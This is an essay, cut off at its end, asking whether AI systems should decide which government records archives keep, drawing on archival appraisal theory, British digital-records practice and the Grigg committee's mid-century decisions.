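# Should an AI system decide what a society preserves?

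## What does it mean to decide what a society remembers?

Archives keep a small part of the records that governments, companies and other organisations produce, and most of the rest is destroyed. Archivists use the word appraisal for both the decision whether a record is worth keeping permanently and the reasoning behind it. For most of its history, appraisal meant opening a file and reading at least some of it. Software now does part of that work. In 2022, records staff at the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the British government, ran an automated tool over more than 5 million items in their old file stores and deleted over 1.5 million of them as redundant, trivial or outdated. *AI Insights* (2025), the government's guidance for officials who manage records, lists the project as a success.

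Deletions like these matter outside the Cabinet Office because they can affect collective memory, which is what a group keeps and passes on about its past through records, institutions and shared accounts. The term goes back to the French sociologist Maurice Halbwachs (1877–1945), who used it more narrowly. In a passage reprinted in *The Collective Memory Reader* (Olick, Vinitzky-Seroussi and Levy, 2011), he argues that only individuals remember, but that they do so as members of groups. A family or a regiment holds on to the part of its past that still means something to its members, and that memory is lost when they die or drift apart. Since a country contains many such groups, it has several collective memories at once, and the same event can be more important in one than in another.

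People never saw much of what they say they remember about their country. In *Historical Memory and Collective Memory*, a chapter of his posthumous book, Halbwachs writes that he remembers Reims because he lived there for a year, but knows that Joan of Arc was there with Charles VII only because he has read or heard it. He calls this kind of knowledge a borrowed memory. Someone has to keep the sources people borrow from, which in literate societies are mostly records.

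Halbwachs kept formal tradition separate from collective memory, but Aleida Assmann is among the scholars who include it. Her *Canon and Archive* (2010) divides what a culture remembers into a canon and an archive. The canon is the small stock of texts, works of art and historical events that a society keeps in active use by teaching them in schools and commemorating them on public holidays. The archive is the much larger stock that it only stores. She illustrates this with a museum, which hangs some paintings in its galleries and leaves others in the cellar. Things can move between the two. Milton, she says, has lost much of his former prestige, and a historian searching the archive may find something that changes what schools teach.

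A society can recover forgotten material only if it has been kept. An archivist who destroys a file changes almost nothing about what people remember today, since hardly anybody knew of the file. The loss falls on later readers, who might have wanted it and may never learn that it existed. Assmann observes that totalitarian states do without a real archive because one authentic document can be enough to discredit the official account.

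### The life of one email

Suppose an official in a British department emails a colleague in October 2026 about the options for a new flood barrier. Her email is a public record as soon as she sends it. *Managing email*, published by The National Archives, which holds the government's permanent records, requires a department to define which emails have business or historical value, keep those in a shared system beside the related documents, and limit what stays in personal mailboxes by a quota or automatic deletion. So the official makes the first decision about whether to keep the email, probably within minutes and with other things on her mind. If she leaves it in her mailbox, it may be deleted automatically before anyone else has considered it.

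If she files it, the email comes under a retention schedule, an approved rule for how long an organisation keeps a class of records and whether it then destroys or archives them. The rule usually applies to the container and rarely to a single message. At the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, a team that wants a new site on the shared system fills in a form about the site's purpose and value. An automatic process then labels the site, and everything added later inherits the label. A department that works this way would decide how long to keep the flood email based on a judgement about her team, made before she wrote it.

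For old material that never received a rule, *AI Insights* recommends a first review five to ten years after its creation, to clear out what the department no longer needs. Under the Public Records Act, departments must transfer records of historical value to the National Archives, or to another approved place, within 20 years of their creation. A second review before that deadline determines whether each record is preserved permanently, destroyed, or returned to the department for a further fixed period. This second review is appraisal in the full sense, and its criteria have changed more than once since the nineteenth century. Staff must also check the records they select for sensitive content, such as bank details or matters of national security, before the public may read them.

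The procedure dates from when records were on paper. The Cabinet Office's *Better Information for Better Government* (2017) describes how each file was kept in one place, its owner judged its long-term value once it was no longer in daily use, and specialists chose what to transfer after thirty years. With email, records were no longer reliably kept in one place. Officials stopped filing, or filed in their own way, because using the available systems meant interrupting their work. Sir Alex Allan's *Digital Records Review* (2015) found a mass of badly organised digital data on the shared drives of almost every department.

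Nobody knows with much precision how large that mass is. In *Alexa, is this a historical record?*, Kuppili Venkata, Young and colleagues repeat an informal estimate from the 2017 programme of 16 billion emails and 3 billion documents across the British government, or about 5 petabytes (5 million gigabytes). They add that the total grows by around 9 billion documents a year, a figure that presumably includes emails. Departments used to select between 2% and 5% of their paper records for transfer. The same share of the emails alone would be between 320 million and 800 million, though Kuppili Venkata and colleagues think that duplicates and ephemera may push the digital percentage lower.

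The 2017 total was rough when it was new and is now nine years old. A later figure covers only one collection, but it gives a better sense of the working time involved. In the Cabinet Office's *Conquering the Digital Heap* (2023), David Canning, the department's head of digital records, describes 11 million files that one person would need 59 years to read, even at about 850 files every working day, or roughly half a minute each. Fifty-nine people could finish in a year for a little over £2 million, or less than 20 pence a file, which is a manageable cost for one department. At the same rate, reading all 19 billion items in the 2017 estimate would cost about £3.5 billion. That is a crude calculation, but it explains why departments look to software.

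The pressure also came late. In 2020 the National Archives held only about 31 terabytes of born-digital records, excluding its archive of government websites, because the records then being transferred dated from the 1990s, when many offices still printed their emails. British departments had switched to working digitally by about the mid-2000s. The transfer deadline is 20 years, so the records from those years are falling due now.

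### The proposal to keep everything

If appraisal is this laborious, an archive could try to do without it. Yeo (2019) notes in *Can we keep everything?* that before digital technology, archivists routinely justified selective destruction by arguing that storage space was expensive and that useless papers made the important ones hard to find. Cheap disks and full-text search have weakened both arguments.

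Van der Werf and van der Werf (2022) argue in *Will archivists use AI to enhance or to dumb down our societal memory?* that whole systems should be preserved as they stood, since long-term offline storage is now stable, secure and affordable. An email taken out of its thread and mailbox loses the context that made it intelligible, they write, and even duplicates carry information. Later generations can then use AI to filter the material by their own criteria. Using AI to delete material, they add, would make present-day errors of judgement permanent. In 2017 the Cabinet Office also saw advantages in keeping whole systems, because officials would no longer have to file anything and analysts would gain a very rich body of data.

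The usual argument against keeping everything is cost, which is a weaker reason than it looks. Somebody has to move digital files to new systems every few years, and the Cabinet Office describes each migration as complex and never free. Kuppili Venkata and colleagues add that growth in volume cancels the savings from cheaper storage. But *Our Digital Legacy*, an essay from an archivist's perspective, dismisses much of the talk about the high price of digital preservation as alarmist, and a government that thought a complete record important enough could pay for it anyway. There is also an environmental objection. Kuppili Venkata and colleagues cite work by Pendergrass and others on the harm that computing equipment does, and on the need to count it when deciding what to keep. It is hard to say how much this should weigh without a figure for the energy each kept record uses, particularly as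 running a language model over a few billion emails to decide which to delete also uses energy.

The law is a more serious obstacle, and it was the Cabinet Office's main ground for rejecting the idea. Government email is full of personal data. The Data Protection Act of 1998 forbade keeping such data longer than its purpose required, and the European regulation that replaced it has the same rule. Van der Werf and van der Werf would have archivists protect privacy later, when a reader asks for access. That addresses worries about disclosure, but the law also restricts storage. The regulation makes an exception for archiving in the public interest, but a department would probably struggle to apply it to a mass of email that nobody has appraised.

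A complete archive would serve collective memory poorly if it stayed closed. Canning points out that if his team had kept all 11 million files, they would still have had to check every one for sensitive content before releasing it. Van der Werf and van der Werf concede that agencies already fail to identify sensitive material reliably at scale, and so cannot open collections to researchers. Reviewing files only on request saves effort on those nobody ever wants, which may be most of them, but a historian then has to ask for documents in a collection she is not yet allowed to search.

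Kuppili Venkata and colleagues observe that if nobody selects material when it is deposited, the archive or its users have to do it later. Moss, Thomas and Gollins argue in *The Reconfiguration of the Archive as Data to Be Mined* that archivists will have to treat large digital collections as data to mine, because nobody can read them through as texts. If the archive were to open, a historian would depend on software to decide which few hundred of its several billion emails she looked at.

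None of this justifies the old figure of 2% to 5%, which dates from when records were kept on shelves. In its guidelines on selecting digital heritage, UNESCO (2021) says that collecting all of it is economically and technically impossible, but warns that taking only the "best" may introduce bias and prevent anyone from studying the whole. The guidelines allow an institution to capture material now and select from it later. The United States has taken another middle course with Capstone, under which agencies keep the entire email accounts of certain senior officials. Capstone is appraisal by job title, since somebody still decides which jobs matter, although the Cabinet Office discussed it as similar to keeping everything. There is a good case for keeping far more than archives did when records were on paper. Keeping everything is impractical, more because of privacy law and the need to review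 records for sensitive content than because of the price of disks.

### Deletion and ranking

Because historians depend on search software, a system can also shape what people remember by keeping a record but ranking it where nobody looks. Assmann similarly distinguishes active forgetting, which destroys things, from passive forgetting, in which things fall out of attention but survive, as in an attic, until someone comes across them. Deletion is a form of active forgetting, and low ranking is a form of passive forgetting. If a system deletes a record that should have been kept, there is nothing left to find, but a better search engine or a persistent researcher can still find a record that was badly ranked.

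The distinction between active and passive forgetting is less clear in practice, for two reasons. Assmann quotes the seventeenth-century physician Sir Thomas Browne on ancient urns that had lasted underground in Norfolk better than the monuments of emperors, but digital files do not survive neglect so well. If nobody moves a low-ranked file to the next system, it becomes unreadable, so passive forgetting has the same result as active forgetting, only more slowly. Ranking can also lead directly to deletion. Microsoft's Focused Inbox moves messages that it predicts to be unimportant to a second tab, where they remain available. *AI Insights* suggests that records staff might then give those messages a shorter retention period. A prediction about what a user wants to read that day would therefore affect how long the messages are kept.

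### How much to hand over

"Letting AI decide" can mean several quite different arrangements. It helps to separate four levels of delegation.

1. The system sorts records for a person. A language model summarises a folder whose title reveals little, and a records manager reads the summary and makes the decision.
2. The system recommends what to delete. A tool flags a folder as worthless and gives its reason, and an official approves or refuses. One commercial product in the National Archives' trials worked in a similar way, suggesting a label for each document that became final only when a records manager had accepted or corrected it.
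3. The system deletes under standing approval. Officials test a model on a sample of records, accept the result, and let it remove whatever it classes as worthless while it logs titles and reasons.
4. The system sets the criteria itself. The nearest thing in *AI Insights* is a clustering algorithm that groups similar sites and mailboxes and so builds the classification scheme to which retention rules attach. In the guidance, staff validate and name every group. Take that step away, and the software has drawn the categories that determine what survives.

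At level 1, the question is mostly whether the tool helps. A poor summary wastes a records manager's time or misleads her, but she can open the folder and check. By level 3, nobody looks at most of the files before they are discarded, so a great deal depends on how often the system errs. People can estimate this by comparing its decisions on a sample with their own, but only if they have already settled what is worth keeping. At level 4, the system also sets that standard, so a perfect score against it would prove nothing. The question becomes one of legitimacy, or whether anyone has given the system, or could give it, the right to make a choice that binds people who had no part in it. Accuracy doesn't settle this, because a committee of archivists could have that right and a system that makes fewer mistakes could lack it.

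The boundaries between the levels are less clear than the list suggests. The tool the Cabinet Office built relies on what staff call the Lexicon, a list of words and phrases that tend to appear in documents of historical value. People wrote the Lexicon and revise it, so an outsider who could see it could object to a particular phrase. A model that learns from thousands of labelled examples also applies criteria, but nobody wrote them down, so the official who approves its recommendations at level 2 may be approving a standard she has never seen.

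## Who has set the criteria until now?

For a long time, archivists preferred to have no criteria. According to van der Werf and van der Werf, nineteenth-century archivists saw appraisal as undesirable interference, and the period's most influential manual, published by three Dutch archivists in 1898, warns against destroying records and does not discuss appraisal. Twentieth-century governments produced more paper than archives could keep, so someone had to choose. Archivists have argued ever since about who should choose and what they should look for.

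To compare the arguments on a single case, suppose a city welfare office closes after twenty years and leaves 50,000 case files. Each holds an application form, a caseworker's notes on home visits, some letters and a decision. The office also leaves staff manuals, minutes of managers' meetings, annual statistics and a shelf of appeals. The archive has room for only a small part of these records.

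### Leaving it to the office

Sir Hilary Jenkinson, of the Public Record Office in London, held that archivists should not choose which records to keep. In his *Manual of Archive Administration* (1922), he argued that records are good evidence because officials made them to get their work done, with no thought of what historians might want. If an archivist selects among them, he brings in the tastes of his own day, and later readers can no longer tell whether the surviving records reflect the office's work or his preferences. Jenkinson therefore wanted the administrators who had made the records to decide what to destroy, for their own business reasons, and the archivist to look after whatever they passed on.

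The Public Record Office later issued a pamphlet with a usable test of business need, which Schellenberg (1956) quotes at length in *The Appraisal of Modern Public Records*. Under this test, an organisation should keep roughly the documents that would let someone else carry on its work if all the present staff disappeared. The welfare office would therefore keep its manuals, policy minutes and accounts, and the files of anyone still receiving money. It would destroy almost all closed case files once the last debt or appeal had lapsed.

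Offices, however, have interests of their own. Ham's *The Archival Edge* reports that New York City's archivist told a newspaper in 1969 that, apart from the mayors' papers, he tried to keep only what would help the city defend or bring a lawsuit. In *Uberlieferungsbildung*, a 1991 talk, Booms, the retired president of the German Federal Archives, recalls timid officials who wanted to destroy everything they had been involved in, and others who wanted to keep it all. This weakens Jenkinson's argument on its own terms. He trusted records because their makers were not thinking of posterity, but an official who also decides which records survive has good reason to think of it.

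His idea persisted in Britain, where the Grigg committee of 1954 made a department's continuing need for a file the test at the first of two reviews. But the idea could not help an archive that had already received more records than it could hold. The United States founded its National Archives in 1934 with a large backlog. Fishbein describes its appraisers facing an "appalling mass of records", much of it of temporary value, with significant papers buried in it. By 1940 they were giving more attention to disposal than to conservation, and wartime demands for office space pushed them further toward disposal.

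### Giving it to the archivist

Theodore Schellenberg, who worked at the US National Archives, described how archivists could choose which records to keep. He separated a record's primary value, its use to the office that made it, from its secondary value, its use to everyone else. In his scheme, officials can judge primary value, while archivists are responsible for judging secondary value, which takes two forms.

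Evidential value is what a record shows about how an agency was organised and what it did. Schellenberg thought this was the more definite test, since any archivist would agree that a government should be able to account for itself. It also allows archivists to destroy a great many records. Records from lower in the hierarchy generally have less evidential value, because senior officials make policy and receive reports on the results. The records staff of the Office of Price Administration, which controlled American prices and rationing during the Second World War, documented the agency's main programmes with less than 1% of the programmes' records. Schellenberg wrote that a few case files were enough to show the procedure for labour disputes.

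A record's informational value comes from the information it contains about people, places and events, whichever office made it. Schellenberg's *Informational Values* (1956), a chapter of the same bulletin, has the archivist apply three tests in order. The first is uniqueness, or whether the information exists elsewhere in as full and usable a form. The second is form, which covers how concentrated the information is and whether a reader could use the records without expensive equipment. Importance comes last because it is the least certain, and Schellenberg admits that in judging it the archivist is "in the realm of the imponderable". Schellenberg wants the archivist to serve the government's needs first and then those of scholars and the public, usually giving priority to historians and other social scientists.

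Schellenberg had a case much like the welfare office. The Farm Security Administration, a Depression-era agency, lent money to farmers on relief and kept a file on each. The files were rich in social detail, but there were far too many to store, so the archive kept 3% of them, taking every file from typical counties in 134 farming areas. The same share of the city's 50,000 files would be 1,500, perhaps everything from a few typical neighbourhoods. An archivist following Schellenberg would also keep the manuals, minutes and statistics, and a handful of cases to show how staff handled a claim. He would not look for remarkable individuals, because he could not know which claimants would later become notable.

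Schellenberg was willing to let good summary reports stand in for masses of routine files. This has a weakness, because he warns in the same chapter that agencies' periodic reports are usually uncritical and contain little that is unfavourable to the agency. If caseworkers at a welfare office treated some claimants badly, its annual report would probably not mention it.

The broader objection was that Schellenberg's method depends on predicting research. Lockwood, an archivist at the same institution, observes that when Schellenberg wrote, the methods and subjects of academic history had been fairly stable for about half a century. Archivists could therefore guess what historians would want. Then historians turned to cities, immigrants, black Americans and the poor. Ham complained that archives founded urban collections only after historians had rediscovered the city, which made the archivist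 "a weathervane moved by the changing winds of historiography".

Even the test of form has aged badly, although Schellenberg counted it among the matters an archivist could settle by ascertainable facts. He rated punched cards low because hardly anyone could afford to read them, and advised against keeping raw data just in case someone might one day use it. Both positions were sensible in 1956. Van der Werf and van der Werf think that archivists repeated the mistake on a much larger scale from the 1980s, when they refused electronic records that they did not know how to handle. No theory of appraisal recommended putting a record's technical difficulty above any judgement of its content, but in their view this is what happened, and offices destroyed or abandoned most of the electronic records produced so far.

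### Asking the people of the time

In *Society and the Formation of a Documentary Heritage*, Booms (1972) looked for a standard that did not depend on guessing the future. He was partly answering the East German archivist Hans-Joachim Schreckenbach, who had claimed that only a socialist society could solve the problem of archival value. Booms replied that the East German rules were the West German ones with Marxist phrases added. Both ranked records by the office's function and place in the hierarchy, so they judged the standing of the office and not the contents of its records. He later argued that nobody can assume in advance that the records of a president's office matter more than those of a social security office far below it, an example that bears directly on the welfare files.

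He himself proposed that archivists judge records by the values of the society that produced them. He reasoned that selection is irreversible and so needs a fixed standard. What people thought important in 1970 will not change, but the archivist's own values will have changed in twenty years. Archivists should study the published opinion of a period of five, ten or at most twenty years, and draw up a documentation plan that ranks its events and developments by how important people thought they were. They should then keep the records that cover the most important ones in the fewest documents. A team would write the plan, and an advisory council from administration, science, the media and business would discuss it. The archive would preserve the plan with the records, and publish it if possible, so that later historians could see what had guided the choice.

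To decide which of the welfare office's files to keep, the archivist would begin in a newspaper library. If the city had argued for years about benefit fraud or the treatment of unmarried mothers, the archivist would keep the files on those matters. But a change in how staff assessed disability might leave no trace if nobody had written about it.

In a 1991 talk, Booms admitted that no archive in western Europe had used the plan. The first published response came on the day he retired, from a colleague at his own archive, who rejected it completely. He then learned that the East German archivists who had attacked him had quietly drawn up such a plan themselves, finished it in 1984 and classified it. They told him that they had never used it to appraise a single file. It was too abstract, and the published opinion behind it came from newspapers that printed what the party ordered. For the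 late 1980s, when the economy was close to ruin, it required archivists to document the triumph of a fully developed socialist society.

This is a poor test of the idea in a free country, since Booms had said from the start that public opinion must be able to form freely. His advice on the East German records weakens the idea more. He said archivists should appraise them by the standards of a democratic society, because nobody can place himself inside a value system so different from his own. If that is true of East Germany in 1985, it is presumably true to some degree of any society whose values the archivist does not share, so the standard is not fixed after all. An archivist from Dresden told the same conference that her sense of what was important had changed within eighteen months of the regime's collapse.

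By then Booms had cut the plan down to a chronicle of what people had debated at the time. He had also dropped the advisory council, having found that historians always favour the records useful for their own research. Archivists would start with the chronicle, then study which office was responsible for what, and only then turn to the files. He suggested a cruder method for long alphabetical runs of cases. From the files of an office that handled health benefits for public employees, he would take every surname beginning with "La", once every five years. This method takes little work and prevents the archivist's opinion of individual claimants from affecting the selection. But it is hardly neutral, since surnames follow descent. In the imaginary city, the "La" files might include several Vietnamese families called Lam and no Nguyens.

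### Looking for what is missing

The approaches so far all begin with existing records. In his 1974 address as president of the Society of American Archivists, Ham, then Wisconsin's state archivist, asked about records that did not exist. He said archivists had a duty to leave the future a representative record of human experience in their time, and were doing it badly. He cited the historian Howard Zinn, who had told the same society in 1970 that American archives favoured government, business and the military and left the poor in obscurity. Ham's own example was that no archival finding aid in a Midwestern state well known for its beer mentioned brewing, so a researcher a thousand years from now might conclude that brewing was unknown in Milwaukee.

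Ham wanted archives to stop competing for the same collections, agree on what needed documenting, and seek out the records. His institution held the papers of civil rights, student and anti-war groups from the 1960s, and he thought most of those papers would have been lost if his staff had not approached the groups before they dissolved. Where no record existed, the archivist could make one by recording interviews, taking photographs or sending out questionnaires. Schellenberg had already complained that archives were losing the most important decisions because they were made by telephone, but he had not proposed that archivists contact the people involved to fill the gap.

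In *Who Controls the Past*, Samuels (1986) proposed a procedure for achieving this ambition, called the documentation strategy. A group of archivists, records creators and historians chooses an issue, activity or region, works out what evidence a later reader would need, compares this with what exists, and arranges for institutions to collect what is missing. Applied to welfare in the city, the strategy might lead the archive to keep only a small sample of the case files, because they record only the caseworkers' side. The group would concentrate on interviewing former claimants and acquiring the privately held papers of a claimants' union.

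Abraham (1991), in *Collection Policy or Documentation Strategy*, reviewed twenty years of literature and suspected that the difference between a documentation strategy and an ordinary collecting policy was more apparent than real. Booms takes a more serious complaint from the archivist Jane Turner, that material gathered around a subject can be used to answer only the questions its collectors had in mind. Someone who later consults the welfare interviews about rents, for example, may find that the interviewers never asked about them. Another problem is that a group can notice something is missing only if it already has an idea of what a full picture would contain, so the archivist's own view of society, which Jenkinson wanted to exclude, now determines what the archive looks for.

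### Functions before files

In *Documentation Strategy*, Terry Cook credits Samuels with single-handedly starting archivists' rethinking of appraisal. Cook worked at the National Archives of Canada, which adopted his method, macroappraisal, around the same time. He agreed with Booms that value comes from society, and denied that it comes from either the creators of records or the researchers who use them. But he thought archivists should study how a society has organised itself to get things done, rather than try to measure public opinion directly. For a government archive, this means studying the government's functions and programmes.

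The archivist first works out what a programme was for, which offices ran it and how much freedom they had. Then she asks whether citizens complied, complained, appealed or managed to change it. She ranks functions and offices on that basis, and opens files mainly to check her conclusions. The work is possible because she is ranking a few hundred functions rather than several million files.

At the welfare office, the number of case files Cook's archivist kept would depend on how much discretion the staff had. If staff paid a fixed rate by formula, the files would add little to the manual and the statistics, and the archivist could discard nearly all of them. If caseworkers could decide for themselves who counted as living alone, the files would be the only evidence of how they used that power. The archivist would then keep many of them, probably starting with the appeals, where claimants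 argued back in their own words.

Booms objected to judging records by function in 1972, well before Cook's method existed. He wrote that the activities of government offices do not add up to the life of a society, and that analysing an office reveals little about the content of its files. Cook's attention to citizens partly answers this objection, since an archivist who looks for conflict will find things that a ranking by seniority would miss, but citizens still appear only where the government wrote something down about them. The two men's methods had moved closer together by 1991, when Booms made the study of administrative structure a step in his own.

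### The silences in every scheme

The archive would probably destroy most of the 50,000 files under any of these approaches. *Bots, Seeds and People* (Summers and Punzalan, 2017) calls selection highly subjective in practice and says it reflects the values of a privileged few. It also quotes a warning that whole communities go missing when there is "no path into the archive for them".

The anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot gave the best-known account of how this happens in *Silencing the Past* (1995). He argued that silences enter history at four moments: when sources are made, when they are assembled into an archive, when they are retrieved to tell a story, and when people decide in retrospect which stories matter. Appraisal is part of the second moment, so better criteria cannot prevent silences that arise at the other three. If a receptionist at the welfare office sent a woman away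 without giving her a form, there is no file on her to appraise. If the historians who use the archive care only about budgets, keeping every home-visit report will not put claimants into their books.

Trouillot's main example is also a problem for Booms's view. In 1791 enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue began the revolt that made Haiti independent in 1804. Trouillot held that most Europeans of the time could not conceive of slaves planning and winning a revolution, so they blamed outside agitators or the planters' mistakes. The values of contemporaries are a fact about the past, as Booms said, but published opinion mostly reflects the values of those who got into print. An archivist who used it to rank French colonial records might have kept a great deal about lost sugar revenue and much less about what the rebels wanted.

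Any selection leaves things out, so gaps alone cannot count against one scheme more than another, but a pattern in the gaps can. Zinn charged that the same people were absent every time, and a larger sample chosen in the same way would not have helped them.

In *Archives, Records, and Power* (2002), Joan Schwartz and Terry Cook argued that archivists have power over what later generations can know, and have long hidden it, even from themselves, by claiming to be neutral custodians. They concluded that archivists, who cannot give up this power, should use it openly and answer for it, which includes recording what they chose and why. For example, a catalogue note might say that the archive kept 1,500 welfare files from four neighbourhoods and destroyed the rest. The note cannot restore the lost files, but it keeps historians from assuming that the four neighbourhoods represent the whole city.

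Some communities stopped waiting for archivists and set up their own archives. In a community archive, the people whom the records concern collect them, look after them and decide who may use them. A group of women founded the Lesbian Herstory Archives in New York in 1974 and ran it for years from a private apartment, on the principle that it should stay within the community and off university campuses. The Black Cultural Archives in London began in 1981 in a similar spirit. Such archives can influence which sources are created, which an official archive receiving government files generally cannot. They are also often short of money and dependent on a few volunteers, and they may favour a community's prominent members or leave out what embarrasses it. If former claimants set up an archive of the welfare office, the founders would probably be those who had belonged to the union. Still, their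 collection and the city's would have different gaps, and a historian with both could check one against the other.

Schellenberg thought complete consistency in judging informational value was impossible and also undesirable, because when archivists disagree, one institution may preserve what another discards.

### What a machine could take over

If Jenkinson was right, software has no selection to do in the archive. Officials may still destroy records their office no longer needs, and he would have had little reason to object if they used a tool to find them. The Cabinet Office's clear-out followed his approach in that a department was sorting its own files. But staff built the Lexicon to identify historical value, which Jenkinson did not want anyone to consider at that point.

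Schellenberg's scheme is easier to divide between people and machines. Whether a record duplicates another, or whether a published table already contains its figures, is a question of fact, and software can compare far more documents than an archivist can. A level 2 system, which recommends deletions to a person, could do much of the checking for uniqueness. It would still need access to information about what exists outside the collection, which Schellenberg insisted the archivist must know. Importance is harder to leave to software, because he denied that anyone could reduce it to exact standards. He also valued disagreement between institutions, and if every archive bought the same system, the country would lose the protection of one archivist keeping what another would have thrown away.

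Booms came to suspect that his plan had been too theoretical for anyone to use. A language model could make it more concrete by reading every surviving newspaper of a decade and listing what people argued about, with the number of articles on each topic. That would not solve the East German problem, since the list could be no better than the newspapers it drew on. Someone would also have to decide whether an issue that filled the front pages for a month mattered more than one that filled the letters column for ten years.

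For Ham and Samuels, the most useful tool would be software that never deleted anything. It could compare the finding aids of every archive in a state with a list of the state's industries and report that none of the finding aids mentioned beer. It could not detect a topic missing from both the finding aids and the list, and a system trained to sort the city's welfare files would have no information about the people the office had turned away. Web archiving already divides the work in this way. Summers and Punzalan describe how archivists give a crawler, a program that follows links and saves pages, a list of starting addresses and a limit on how far to go. However well the crawler works, it will miss any site that is not on the list and cannot be reached from it within that limit.

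Cook's method is the hardest for a machine to apply, because nearly all the judgement comes before anyone opens a file. Somebody has to conclude that the dealings between caseworkers and claimants matter more than how the office bought its furniture, and that those dealings went wrong where caseworkers had discretion to decide who lived alone. If archivists reach those conclusions and a system then picks out the matching files, the system is at level 2, or at level 3 if it also deletes the rest under standing approval. A system that ranked the functions itself would be at level 4. To do that well, it would need a view of how the city treated its poor and why anyone should later want to know.

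## Is there a right answer about what is worth preserving?

Two archivists who disagree about whether to keep a welfare file may be like two doctors who disagree about a diagnosis, where at least one is wrong, or like two sisters who disagree about which of their grandmother's belongings to keep, where it is less obvious that anyone is wrong. If there is a right answer, an AI system could find it more often than an archivist does, and a test could show this. If there isn't, it is unclear what a test of the system's accuracy would measure.

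### Four views of value

One answer starts from Jenkinson's idea that records are evidence of an office's work, whatever anyone later thinks of them. If an archive exists to preserve such evidence, a record is worth keeping to the extent that it adds to what the other records already show. On this view, a correct appraisal keeps the smallest set of papers from which a careful outsider could work out what the office did and why. Someone could test a selection of a welfare office's files, for example, by giving them to a reader who had never heard of the office and asking her how it handled disputed claims.

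Every paper is evidence of something. A receipt for biscuits shows what the managers ate at their meetings. To rank it below a claimant's appeal, the archivist has to decide which of the office's activities are worth keeping evidence of, and he can't find that out from the papers. Booms wrote more generally that documents have no value that anyone can discover inside them, and that an archivist can rank them only by relating them to something whose value is already beyond question.

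Booms thought the values of the society that made the records determine which are worth preserving, because people, archivists included, learn what to value from the society they live in. On this view, a correct appraisal ranks records as people of the time would have ranked the events documented in them, and an archivist can get that ranking wrong. But learning values from a society doesn't make those values right. A society can be mistaken about what deserves attention, as European opinion was about the revolution in Saint-Domingue.

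On a third view, the use view, a record is worth the benefit of all its future uses minus the cost of keeping it. Money spent on keeping a record is well spent only if somebody eventually uses the record. Every case then has a right answer, but nobody can know it when the decision has to be made, so the archivist has to bet. If a file had one chance in 10,000 of settling a question worth £5,000 to someone, it would be worth spending up to 50 pence to keep it, but in practice nobody has either number. A reasonable bet can also turn out badly, so "correct" might mean correct in hindsight or sensible at the time. Archivists' choices also affect the demand they are trying to predict, since historians can write only from what survives.

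The plural view denies that the value of records can be reduced to one quantity. One record may prove a pension claim and another may show a woman who her father was, and there is no common unit for comparing their value. Suppose the archive has room for either the minutes of the managers' meetings or a box of 200 letters from claimants, and the archivist can't say which is better. If the two were exactly equal in value, adding one letter to the box would settle the matter, but it plainly wouldn't. So neither is better and they are not equal, which means that no single scale ranks them.

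Some appraisals are still wrong on the plural view, such as destroying one record and keeping another that costs as much to keep and is worse in every respect. In other cases, several different selections can be correct, and the archivist owes people her reasons more than a proof. The plural view is probably the most accurate of the four, because each of the others leaves out something that archivists have good reason to care about. It also makes an AI system's selections the hardest to score.

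### The Grigg committee and family history

The four views give different verdicts on a decision that many people now regret. In the 1950s the Grigg committee advised the British government not to keep records just because they would help people trace their families. The committee was set up partly because of concerns about cost. Rock's *Brief history of record management at the National Archives* describes Winston Churchill's dismay at a 1952 plan to spend £300,000 on filing cabinets for government offices, and his suggestion that officials pay more attention to destroying old papers. The committee's report (Committee on Departmental Records, 1954) found that the Public Record Office held about 207,000 feet of records, some from before the Norman Conquest. Departments had nearly three times as much waiting to be transferred there.

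The committee conceded that nobody could forecast with certainty what historians would want. The rules of the time nevertheless required junior clerks to predict this, though they had no experience of judging papers for historical interest. The committee proposed instead that, within five years of a file going out of use, a departmental officer would ask only whether the department was likely to need it again. The committee thought this would catch nearly everything of historical interest, because departments need precedents. Meat rationing was due to end in 1954, for example, but a government might have to bring it back, so officials would keep the main papers on it. Departments estimated that they could destroy 50% to 90% of their papers at this stage. At 25 years, an archivist would help to review the rest and could consider historical interest directly. The committee admitted that historians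 would lose some things they would have wanted, but expected any other workable system to lose more.

Departmental need was no guide to whether to keep what the committee called "particular instance" papers, meaning long runs of similar files about different people, firms or places. A ministry has little use for a soldier's pension file after he dies. The pension files from the First World War alone filled about 120,000 feet of shelving, more than half as much as the whole Public Record Office. The committee cited "the frightening considerations of bulk" and proposed keeping such papers only where a statistical sample could represent the whole. It said archives should keep nothing solely for its genealogical or biographical use, apart from the registers of births, marriages and deaths. It left the choice of particular series to a further inquiry.

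A second committee, under the judge Lord Denning, applied the same principle to court records in 1966. The National Archives' *The Denning Committee on Legal Records* describes its most controversial recommendation, which was to destroy almost all original wills made after 1858. Interest in family history was growing fast by then, and the protests were so bitter that an advisory council had to consult people again. Family history later became one of the main uses of archives. In a 1977 House of Lords exchange recorded in Hansard, Lord Teviot pointed out that records now had scientific, political, economic and even geographical uses as well as historical ones, and the Lord Chancellor agreed.

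The Grigg committee had at least consulted the people most likely to object. The Society of Genealogists told it that asking for service records to be kept for genealogy would be unreasonable, and that its members made little use of the Public Record Office. One could conclude that the committee was right by the values of 1954 and that values then changed.

Its own report gives some reason for doubt. In the year to March 1952, officials received 127 enquiries about old passenger lists, some from people looking for relatives who had emigrated. In one year, the War Office received about 29,000 enquiries that required staff to consult soldiers' personal records, although many were presumably about pensions. People already wanted information about particular individuals, and few would have called themselves genealogists. The later growth was probably in the number of people with the time and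 means to look.

On the evidence view, the committee made no mistake, since a good sample of pension files shows how the ministry treated pensioners, and the rest mainly add names. On the social view, the answer depends on which period's values are the standard. If it is 1954, the genealogists' consent counts in the committee's favour. Booms would have used the values of the period that produced the records, and a country that carved the names of its dead on memorials in thousands of villages presumably thought individual soldiers worth recording, which counts against the committee. On the use view, the committee made a bad forecast. It treated low demand in 1954 as a guide to later demand, even though it had just said that nobody could make such forecasts.

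The plural view supports a narrower criticism. With so little space, archives had to destroy most case papers, and it was reasonable to put some other purposes ahead of genealogy. But the committee's rule gave genealogy no weight, even where the records would have taken up very little space. That was a mistake in 1954, regardless of what happened to family history afterwards. Until 1929 the Admiralty kept a central register with one page for every sailor, which grew by four feet a year in peacetime. The War Office's papers on individual soldiers grew by 400 feet. The committee did ask the later inquiry to look for papers that held the most information in the least space, which might have favoured the register. Under its general principle, though, families' interest could not have been a reason to keep either set of records.

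### Duties to remember

A soldier's grandchildren have an interest in his record. Some philosophers go further and argue that people have duties to remember. If they are right, a record might be worth keeping even if nobody asked for it.

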